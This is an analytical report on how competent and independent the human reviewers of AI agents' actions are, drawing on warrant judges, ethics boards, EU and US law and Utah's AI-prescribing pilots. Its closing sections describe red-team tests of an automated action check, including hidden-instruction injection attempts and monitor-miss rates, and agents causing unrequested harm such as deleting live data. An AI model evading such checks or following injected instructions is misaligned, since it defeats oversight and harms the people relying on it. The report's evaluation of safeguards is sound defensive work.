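Utah's judges meet both of the Tampa conditions. They don't work for the police, and about 93% of those in the study were lawyers. Legal training seems to make judges stricter. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds that a judge with a law degree approved an application were about 0.4 times the odds for a judge without one, though the study had too few non-lawyers to estimate the effect precisely. Former prosecutors were also less likely to approve applications than other judges, which surprised the researchers and suggests that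 having worked for one side is a poor guide to a judge's independence.

But a reviewer can be independent and competent on paper and still protect people badly. The judge on call in Utah also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, many of them at night. Blanch told the newspaper about setting a ringtone like an air-raid siren to avoid sleeping through a request. In 2026 another Utah judge, Kasey Wright, stepped down after less than two years and called the general workload "not sustainable", according to KSL.com's *Judge resigns, says workload for Utah courts is 'not sustainable'*. Hasty review predates the electronic system. When researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings in 1980, the median length was two minutes and 12 seconds.

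A judge with more time would still hear only from the police, because evidence could disappear if the person whose home they want to search knew about the application. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, entered the home of Breonna Taylor, who was not a suspect, and shot her dead. According to reports that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, the judge had signed five warrants in 12 minutes. The application offered little or no evidence that Taylor's home met the conditions for entry without warning, and a slower reader might have noticed. Later investigations also found that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant. No judge could have discovered that from the application, even with more time. To catch a false statement, a reviewer needs a source of facts that the requester doesn't control.

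Judges also rarely learn whether a search turned up what the officer had predicted. The researchers found no arrangement for telling them, so a judge who approves warrants too readily has no way to notice. Judges who heard about the study were shocked that any review took less than a minute. The researchers suspect that nearly all of them overestimate how long they spend on a review.

Several of the proposed remedies would suit a company that uses AI agents. Courts could tell judges how their review times and search outcomes compare with their colleagues', and a second judge could recheck a random sample of decisions. Specialised magistrates could take over the work from judges who now fit it in between other duties. The researchers advise against a compulsory minimum review time, since a judge could simply wait for the time to pass.

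### Britain's double lock

In Britain, two people have to agree before an intelligence agency can intercept someone's communications, an arrangement known as the "double lock". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister first decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. In an urgent case the warrant can start at once, but a commissioner must review it within three working days. The commissioners can also consult a panel of technical experts on questions outside their legal training.

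This is like requiring both the operations manager and an outside chemist to agree to a dose. The minister answers to Parliament for the agency's work and so has some interest in approving it, while the judge has none. The commissioners consider several thousand applications a year and in recent years have typically refused well under 1%. That low rate is as ambiguous as Utah's, partly because a commissioner with doubts can ask for more information before deciding, and the agency may then change or drop its application.

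### Research ethics boards

Medical research has the same basic problem as policing and AI agents. A scientist or a company wants to run a study, and other people bear the risk. In the United States, studies with federal funding and most trials of new drugs and medical devices need prior approval from an institutional review board, a committee that can require changes to a study or reject it.

Federal rules require research ethics boards to be both competent and independent. A board must have at least five members, who together have enough experience and expertise for the research they review. They must include at least one scientist, at least one person from outside science, and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. If the board lacks a particular skill, it can invite a specialist to advise but not to vote. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the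 board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review.

It is sensible to require competence of the board as a whole, because few individuals understand surgery, statistics and how a frightened patient reads a consent form. The independence rule is weaker, because a board of five or more can easily outvote a single outsider. The board can even meet without that person, since the attendance rules require a majority and a non-scientist but not the unaffiliated member.

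The rule is also poorly suited to commercial boards, which are companies that review studies for a fee. They have no stake in a university's grants, but a sponsor who finds one board too strict can take the next study to a competitor, much as the factories in Gujarat could choose their auditors. Even if a board adds a member with no ties to the review company, the company still depends on sponsors for its business.

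### A gel that did not exist

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested research ethics boards with a fake proposal. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens after an operation, then sent a plan for a human trial to three commercial boards. Two rejected it over safety concerns. The third, Coast IRB in Colorado, approved it unanimously.

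Coast's records described the gel as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely stated that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the gel for sale, and the board did not verify this. Coast protested that it was the victim of a fraud, and review boards do normally rely on applicants to be honest. But the other two boards saw that the same proposal was dangerous. Coast soon agreed to stop approving new FDA-regulated studies, and later closed.

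Three boards are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows why it matters whether an applicant can try again. If each board independently rejected a dangerous study two times out of three, all three would reject it about 30% of the time, or (2/3)^3. A sponsor who could approach up to three boards in turn would get an approval about 70% of the time. The FDA considered requiring sponsors to tell a board about earlier reviews but dropped the idea in 2006.

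The investigators also set up a fake review board. They registered it with the Department of Health and Human Services and advertised its services, and a real research company asked it to approve work on a trial involving invasive surgery. The department also accepted the fake device company's paperwork. Officials said they did not check whether the information in such applications was true. Rules on expertise and conflicts of interest were in force, but the department relied on each board's word that it followed them.

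The GAO returned to the subject in 2023, when commercial boards had become much more important. Boards outside universities reviewed 48% of drug research in 2021, up from about 25% in 2012. The country had about 2,300 boards. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year, and the health department's own office aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, a typical board could expect an inspection about once every 17 years.

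Neither agency had worked out whether this was enough. The inspections also mostly checked whether boards followed the required procedures, and Coast could have followed them and still approved the gel. The department had no established way to measure whether boards protect research participants, so the GAO recommended that it bring experts together to examine how to do so.

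## What AI laws and regulators require of human reviewers

Most AI laws require human reviewers to be competent and to have the authority to refuse, but few require them to be independent of the developer or the requester. American rules on search warrants and research ethics boards require both competence and independence, though officials may apply them loosely.

### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

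The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It divides responsibility for this oversight between the "provider", which develops the system, and the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. In the water company's case, the vendor is the provider and the water company is the deployer.

Article 14 covers the provider's part. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that its overseers can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

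- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the support they need.

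These requirements are sensible and would rule out the night clerk, but not the vendor's engineer or the chemist who reports to the operations manager. Even the manager could lawfully oversee the dosing agent after enough training in water chemistry. Neither article mentions a reviewer's ties to the provider or to the person who wants the action, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Neither article protects a reviewer who refuses, so the operations chemist could have full formal authority and still approve half of the dangers they recognised.

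### Two people for a face match

The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter because two people who discuss a match are likely to make the same mistake.

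However, the Act's preamble allows both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. Two detectives on the same case could therefore satisfy the rule, even though both want to find a suspect. The rule also does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in that work can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

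### When the duties begin

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

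Some systems will be exempt for longer. The duties apply to a system put on the market before the new date only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A water company that bought its agent in 2027 could therefore run it for years without a qualified overseer, unless one of the vendor's updates counted as a significant change.

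The Omnibus left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened the Act's general duty on staff knowledge. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to support staff in developing that understanding, and the law expressly does not require them to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change matters most until December 2027, when the stricter duty to appoint competent overseers takes effect.

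### High-risk systems and high-stakes actions

The dosing agent would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components in the supply of water. A system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health, as too low a dose of disinfectant would. The Omnibus excludes AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation", but that would probably not exempt the agent, even if its vendor described it as a tool for saving money on disinfectant.

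Many agents that can take high-stakes actions fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define "agent", and that an agent's legal position depends on where it works, what it does and whose rights it affects. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. For an agent that writes and deploys code, the paper lists transparency and product security duties but not the high-risk rules, even though such an agent could delete a hospital's records. The Act classifies systems by their intended use, so it can require a competent overseer for minor actions in hiring but not for serious ones in software.

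On 19 May 2026, the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines explaining which AI systems are high-risk, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and leave the oversight duties to later guidance, but two of their points affect reviewers.

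The law firm Arthur Cox notes that a company can't take a system out of the draft's high-risk category by adding human involvement, because that doesn't change what the system is for. The draft also treats high-risk uses of a general-purpose agent as intended if the provider presents the agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

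A company can also become a provider. If the water company took a general office agent that was not high-risk and gave it control of the dosing pumps, the company would take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The same organisation would then be responsible for the design, the request and the review. The Omnibus helps a little by requiring the original provider to disclose the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and to give access for testing. The chemist would then have some of the information that the vendor might otherwise withhold. But a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have these obligations.

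### Can a regulator prove that a reviewer was unaware?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a psychological bias, and they doubt that anybody can enforce it as written. It requires providers to enable human overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a state of mind. Courts do infer states of mind, such as intent in a murder trial, but a provider may claim that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which they take to mean that a provider has to check whether its measures work.

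But it is hard to prove that automation bias affected a particular decision. Legal cases usually concern a single failure, which rarely reveals a bias because even a careful reviewer approves some harmful proposals. Re-running the situation as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told and how long they spent on each decision. The Act requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Those logs would help in a case like the 1.2-second insurance denials, but six months might be too short for harms that emerge slowly.

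A court also needs to know what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, the provider of a hiring system treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The system invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who approves the list may have deferred to the machine, or may have reasonably decided that a difference of one person proves little. EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

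Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the explicit placing of the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias on the provider alone, since workload, fatigue and staffing help to cause the bias and the deployer controls those. They argue that "competence" and "support" in Article 26 should be read as giving deployers a similar duty. This reading is plausible, but no court has had the chance to confirm it. They also warn that a provider that worries only about automation bias might design its system to encourage rejections, which would raise the false alarm rate.

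Their remedy is for the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. There is still time for this, because the standard on human oversight is still in preparation. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one standard so far, on quality management.

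A standard could go further and require planted test cases. These avoid much of the problem of proof because their answers are known and they show how often a reviewer is right, not just whether one decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers to find it too costly to require for every high-risk system. For the water company, 30 planted doses at 20 minutes each would take a chemist 10 hours a year, plus the time to write them. That is little time when a mistake could poison people, but perhaps a lot for a firm that sorts a few dozen job applications. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also treats clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem, so a regulator could reasonably begin with the most serious uses.

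### Britain and California: when a human decision counts as human

Data protection law restricts important decisions that no person really makes, but it is hard to say how much a person must contribute. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, even though someone at the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions.

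Britain loosened its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old law prohibited most significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Since February 2026, the new law has generally allowed them, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must be able to learn about the decision, contest it and obtain human intervention. These rights come too late if the decision has already caused irreversible harm. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

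The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that for a review to be meaningful, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, weigh other relevant information, and do more than routinely approve results. It also tells organisations to give staff suitable incentives to override the system where necessary, which few other rules mention. In its audit material, the regulator adds that reviewers need enough independence to challenge decisions. This most naturally means independence of judgement, which doesn't require the reviewer to come from another company, or even from outside the department that wants the decision.

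California's privacy regulations, finalised in September 2025, define human involvement more exactly. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing or loans, have until January 2027 to comply.

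In both California and Britain, a good enough reviewer exempts a decision from the rules. If a Californian employer's recruiter meets the three conditions, the employer is not using "automated decisionmaking technology" and does not have to give applicants the notice and opt-out rights that would otherwise apply. The draft EU guidelines reject this approach for high-risk systems. The exemption gives an employer a reason to exaggerate its recruiter's competence and authority, and the recruiter, who works for the employer, has little reason to object. An independence requirement would therefore be more useful in California and Britain than in the EU, but neither definition includes one.

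### A clinician competent in the specific issue

California's most precise rule on competence is in health insurance. The Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2025, prohibits an insurer's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

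This law is closer than most AI laws to the military's two-person rule, because it requires the reviewer to be competent to make the particular decision under review. It also in effect requires reviewers to spend time on each case, since nobody can consider a patient's history in a second or two. But the law does not set a test of competence, so an insurer can probably rely on a clinician's specialty and experience.

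The Act also sensibly limits the reviewer's workload by letting insurers automate approvals and requiring a clinician only when the decision would go against the patient. The water company could similarly let its agent raise the disinfectant dose within set limits, but send every reduction to a chemist. That would be less safe than automating insurance approvals, because too much disinfectant is also harmful.

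SB 1120 does not require the clinician to be independent of the insurer. Older California law lets patients appeal many denials to an outside reviewer, so the state provides independent review only to patients who appeal.

### Asia

China has an unusually demanding rule, but it applies to research projects, not to an agent's individual actions. Its trial measures on ethics review of science and technology, in force since December 2023, require a review committee of at least seven people. The committee must include specialists in the relevant science and in fields such as ethics or law, as well as members from outside the institution. Anyone with a direct interest in a project must withdraw from its review.

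Projects on a list of riskier work need a second review after the committee approves them. The list includes the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health. A government authority arranges the second review by experts from outside the institution, and members of the original committee cannot take part. The second panel may not be fully independent, though, because the government arranges it and may want the project to go ahead.

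South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists drinking water production as a "high-impact" use of AI, so it covers the water company's case. Operators must arrange for people to manage and supervise such systems, but the Act does not specify what those people must know. Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents, also from January 2026, is more practical. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, training for reviewers in how agents commonly fail, and regular checks on whether the oversight works.

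Diplomatic statements are much vaguer. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither side named any qualification for the humans, and a tired officer who approves every target a machine suggests would satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

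### Rules that do require independence

Several European rules are exceptions to this pattern. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim. Even then, a court or an "independent administrative authority" must normally authorise the use in advance. Article 26 will require police to get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority to search recorded footage for a suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours. It does not explicitly require the administrative authority to be independent, but a court must be able to review that authority's decision. If authorisation is refused, the police must stop and delete the data. Police do not need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime.

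These rules borrow from search warrants and have a judge decide whether the police may search. The two-person rule covers a different decision, whether the face matches. No one in the process has to be both independent and competent. The judge is independent of the police but may know little about facial recognition, and the two verifiers should be competent but may be police officers.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a more modest form of independence. It covers companies such as food delivery apps, which use automated systems to assign work and suspend accounts. The people who oversee those systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, much as in the AI Act. They must also be protected from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing that job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. Overseers still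 work for the platform, so they are not fully independent, but the protection reduces the risk they take when they refuse to accept a system's decision.

The AI Act also requires independence from the developer in one case. Before certain systems go on sale, a "notified body" with no ties to the provider must check that they comply with the Act. The Omnibus introduced a code for bodies qualified to assess emerging technologies such as agentic AI. But these bodies examine the product and don't review its individual decisions, such as a patient's drug dose. For most sensitive uses outside biometrics, including hiring and water supply, the provider assesses compliance itself.

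| Rule on the reviewer | Competent? | Authority to refuse? | Independent of developer? | Independent of requester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, two people for a face match | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, authorising police face searches | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Yes |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
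| UK regulator's guidance | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, in the specific issue | Yes | No | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Not stated | Not stated | No | No |
| China's ethics review measures | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Seven of the nine rules require competence and eight require authority. Only one clearly requires independence from the requester, and none fully requires independence from the developer. The exact counts mean little, because these are prominent rules rather than a random sample, and three come from a single law. Still, the rules require independence so much less often than competence or authority that a few more examples would be unlikely to close the gap.

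### Why legislators leave independence out

This is partly because the AI Act grew out of European product safety law, which makes manufacturers responsible for safe machines and employers for trained operators. A forklift driver, for example, needs training but not independence from the warehouse. This approach works when the main danger is that the operator misunderstands the machine, and the Act's concern with automation bias suggests that its drafters had that danger in mind. It works less well when the main danger is that a manager will use an AI agent to do something harmful.

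Cost is another reason not to require independence. The Omnibus notes that most EU companies are small or medium-sized, and that most of those are very small. In a recruitment agency with five employees, everyone works under the owner, so a rule requiring independent reviewers would force the agency to hire an outsider for every review or stop using the system. This is a good argument for ordinary decisions, but a much weaker one for a company that supplies water to 200,000 people.

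Legislators may also believe that liability already gives companies enough reason to choose careful reviewers, but that incentive may be weak. Bauer points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, will help injured people obtain evidence and, in complex cases, prove that a product was defective. But that law mainly puts pressure on manufacturers, and the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. An operations manager with a savings target for this year may also have changed jobs before any claim over a bad dose reaches court.

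Legislators have mostly required reviewers to be competent rather than independent. Ease of enforcement is a poor explanation for this choice, because competence is harder to verify. An inspector can find out in an afternoon who pays a reviewer and who writes their appraisal, but needs a well-designed test to check whether the reviewer can recognise a dangerous dose.

A legislator who accepts the argument about small firms could still copy the Platform Work Directive's protection for overseers, which doesn't require a company to hire anybody. The Commission might achieve some of this without a new law, because it still has to issue guidelines on Article 26 and could interpret "authority" and "necessary support" to mean that an employer may not punish a reviewer for a reasoned refusal. The chemist would still report to the operations manager, but could cite the guidelines if marked down for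 a refusal in an appraisal.

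## Finding enough qualified outsiders, and the case for automated checks instead

The water company could easily protect the operations chemist from punishment, but finding a chemist with no tie to the manager or the vendor is harder. The people who understand an AI system best usually work for its developer, and the people who understand the task usually work for an organisation that wants it done. Most of the chemists who know how to treat a particular river have probably worked for the company that treats it. If the company insists on a reviewer with no ties at all, it may get someone who can't tell a safe dose from a dangerous one.

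### Waivers for expert advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration has had trouble for decades finding qualified experts who are also independent. It asks committees of outside experts for advice, for example on whether to approve a new drug, but the experts on a disease have often worked for companies that make treatments for it. In 1992 the Institute of Medicine found that the law defined conflicts of interest so broadly that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched".

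GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes how the FDA handles these conflicts today. Before a meeting, members declare their relevant investments, grants and consulting work, along with the financial interests of their spouses and dependent children. If the FDA finds a conflict, it can exclude the member or grant a waiver. It may grant a waiver if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's work. The FDA must publish the size and nature of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

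The FDA now grants few conflict-of-interest waivers. Between 2018 and 2025, its committees on opioid drugs held 17 meetings and sent 496 invitations. Members sat out 15 times because of a conflict, and one received a waiver, for shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms. Conflicts were more common on the committee on cancer drugs, where 673 invitations led to 57 exclusions and 24 waivers. Across all the agency's committees, between zero and almost 4% of participants had a waiver each year from 2015 to 2024.

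These figures suggest that strict rules need not leave a panel without experts. But the FDA can recruit from the whole country, and members may see an invitation as an honour, unlike a request to check pump settings at night. The agency also relies on members' declarations without checking other sources, so it may miss some conflicts. The Gray Sheet's *Study Supports FDA Advisory Committee Conflict-Of-Interest Waivers* describes a less optimistic analysis, commissioned by the FDA, which found that panels with no conflicts at all would be slow and expensive to assemble and would probably exclude many of the best-qualified people.

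### How ties affect votes

The evidence on whether advisers with conflicts of interest do harm is mixed. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reports a 2006 study in which prominent critics of the FDA found that more than a quarter of committee members had financial ties to industry. Excluding those members' votes would not have changed the result of any of the 221 meetings studied.

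That is more reassuring about committees than about a single reviewer. One biased vote among a dozen rarely changes the outcome, but a chlorine dose that needs only one person's approval can go ahead because of that person's bias. Recounting the votes also can't show whether a respected member with a conflict of interest persuaded the others during the discussion.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) found that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote for it, while members who also had ties to its competitors did not. The effect was strongest among people who had served on an advisory board for that company alone. Their odds of voting in its favour were about five times those of comparable members without the tie. If a member without the tie had a 50% chance of voting in favour, this would correspond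 to an 83% chance for a member with it.

The ties may not have caused the votes, because companies may invite experts who already like their products. This matters little when choosing a reviewer, since such an expert leans towards the company either way. The water company should therefore ask what kind of tie a candidate has. A consultant who has worked for several rival vendors of dosing software may still share the industry's assumptions, but is probably a safer choice than one who has worked only for this vendor.

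The company could also copy the waiver. If it searches for a chemist with no ties and finds none, it could appoint one with a small tie, record the tie and the reason for the appointment, and send the record to the water regulator. The operations manager should have no part in granting the waiver.

### Panels, pools and advisers without a vote

A company that can find only a few outsiders could put one on a panel with insiders. Whether this helps depends on how the panel decides. Suppose the panel has three people from the earlier illustrations. The vendor's engineer and the operations chemist would each refuse 40% of harmful proposals, and an equally skilled chemist outside the manager's control would refuse 72%. Suppose also that each would refuse 5% of sound proposals and that their mistakes are unrelated.

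| Who decides | Harmful proposals refused (of 10) | Sound proposals refused (of 490) | Reviewers' hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outsider alone | 7.2 | 25 | 250 |
| All three, by majority vote | 5.1 | 4 | 750 |
| All three, and any one can refuse | 9.0 | 70 | 750 |

(The hours allow 30 minutes per person for each of the 500 proposals.)

With a majority vote, the panel costs three times as much as the outsider alone and stops fewer harmful proposals, because the two insiders can outvote the outsider. Research ethics boards in the United States have the same weakness when they include only one unaffiliated member. If any member can refuse, the panel stops nine in ten harmful proposals but also blocks 70 good changes a year. That may be right for a one-time decision, such as setting the lowest dose the agent may ever propose, but it is a lot to block when the changes are nightly adjustments.

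Several companies could also share a pool of reviewers, who are assigned at random and paid a flat fee from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Sharing makes better use of scarce people, because a chemist from one water company can review another's proposals. But an outside chemist knows less about the local pipes and river. The companies might also go easy on each other, so someone outside the group should recheck a sample.

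Insiders can supply some of the missing local knowledge without making the decision. The FDA's drug committees, which only advise the agency, may include a nonvoting industry representative. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove these representatives where the law allowed, to reduce perceived influence. For an AI agent, removing the developer's engineer from the review altogether would probably be a mistake, because the reviewer would lose the person most likely to know that a sensor reading is unreliable.

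The best arrangement for the water company is probably to have a chemist from a shared pool decide each dose. This reviewer would first read written advice from the engineer and the operations chemist, and would also see readings that neither of them selected.

### 250 hours a year

A chemist who takes 20 minutes to check each proposal and another 10 to record the reasons would spend 250 hours a year on the water company's 500 proposals. That is about 15% of a full-time job, which a company that supplies 200,000 people can afford.

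People cannot practically review everything an agent does. Reviewing the 998,481 tool calls in Anthropic's sample at 30 minutes each would take almost 500,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 300 people. Reviewing only the 0.8% that looked irreversible would take about 4,000 hours, a year's work for two or three people. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, which came out of a scientific meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also conclude that people cannot approve each action. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

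Availability is a harder problem for the water company than total hours. Proposals arrive at night and at weekends, and keeping one chemist on duty around the clock takes about five full-time people, who would share only 250 hours of work a year. If ten companies shared the pool, the chemist on duty would be busy about 29% of the time, and each company would pay for half a post. The pool would be busiest during a flood, when every company on the same river needs a decision at once. It would need extra people on call for floods, and each company would need a safe pump setting to hold while it waits.

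### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing another way to ration reviewers, by checking every case at first and fewer later. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription in advance. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them afterwards, on a daily basis. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

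An earlier Utah pilot with another company, Doctronic, uses similar stages to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, puts the later random sample at about 10% of prescriptions.

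It makes sense to concentrate reviewers at the start, when nobody knows how the system fails. Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent should earn its autonomy through a record of reliability. But a review of 100 cases is likely to miss rare failures. If one prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, the physicians would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one such case among the first 100, and about 45% among the first 600. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

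Reviewing a weekly sample is probably acceptable for acne. Nolla's AI can only choose among preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe cases, and a physician who finds a bad choice the following week can usually still correct it. The same schedule would be reckless for the water company, because reviewers would find a dangerous chlorine dose only after people had drunk the water.

The pilot's weaker point is who employs the reviewers. Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, he talks of passing patients to "our clinicians" when the treatment doesn't work. Nolla developed the system and sells it for $4.99, so a physician who works for Nolla isn't independent of the developer or of the party that gains from the prescription. Physicians have a reason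 to refuse a dangerous prescription, because they want to protect their licences, but they have less reason to report that the AI is mediocre.

Utah has placed some checks on Nolla. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. It also allows the company to share data with outside auditors the state has vetted. In the Doctronic pilot, patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician's review, according to the department's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The department also notes that the state has no financial interest in any company's success.

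The state nevertheless depends heavily on what the companies report. Nolla sends it monthly figures on patients and outcomes. Doctronic supplied the analyses of cases where its AI and its supervising clinicians disagreed, and the reported cases ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), a body of outside experts, complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. The state included board members when it developed the Nolla pilot.

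Utah left the first stage to Nolla's own physicians, and a shortage of doctors doesn't explain why. Reviewing 100 prescriptions at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours. The licensing board could pay a dermatologist with no tie to Nolla to review all of them again, and later to recheck part of each weekly sample.

### The case for replacing the reviewer

If qualified outsiders are hard to find, a company might do better to replace human approval with software that checks each action. Software isn't affected by fatigue or job insecurity, and it can check every step an agent takes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while people refused 13.6%. On this view, a company that insists on a human reviewer is choosing a less effective safeguard because it looks more responsible.

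Anthropic's published data from real use point the same way. Severe unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under the automated check. "Severe" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison has weaknesses besides users choosing their own settings. It counts harm only among flagged sessions, so the result depends on how often each kind gets flagged. If Anthropic's systems flagged automatic sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, harmful sessions would be equally common in both. A model did the grading, and Anthropic sells the product. However, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the check than under the previous default. Automatic sessions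 may therefore contain more actions, which would make the check's record per action better than the figures suggest.

An outside group, Apollo Research, has also tested the check. It spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Over both sets, the share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, it caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

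Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the check switched on. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist such attacks, but it provides little evidence about whether the check helps.

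### Who built the check

Engineers often call a check independent if the agent cannot tamper with it. Bengio and colleagues recommend this for stop controls, which should run outside the agent's reasoning. This requirement is important because a supervisor is useless if the agent can switch it off, but a check that the agent cannot tamper with can still depend entirely on the developer.

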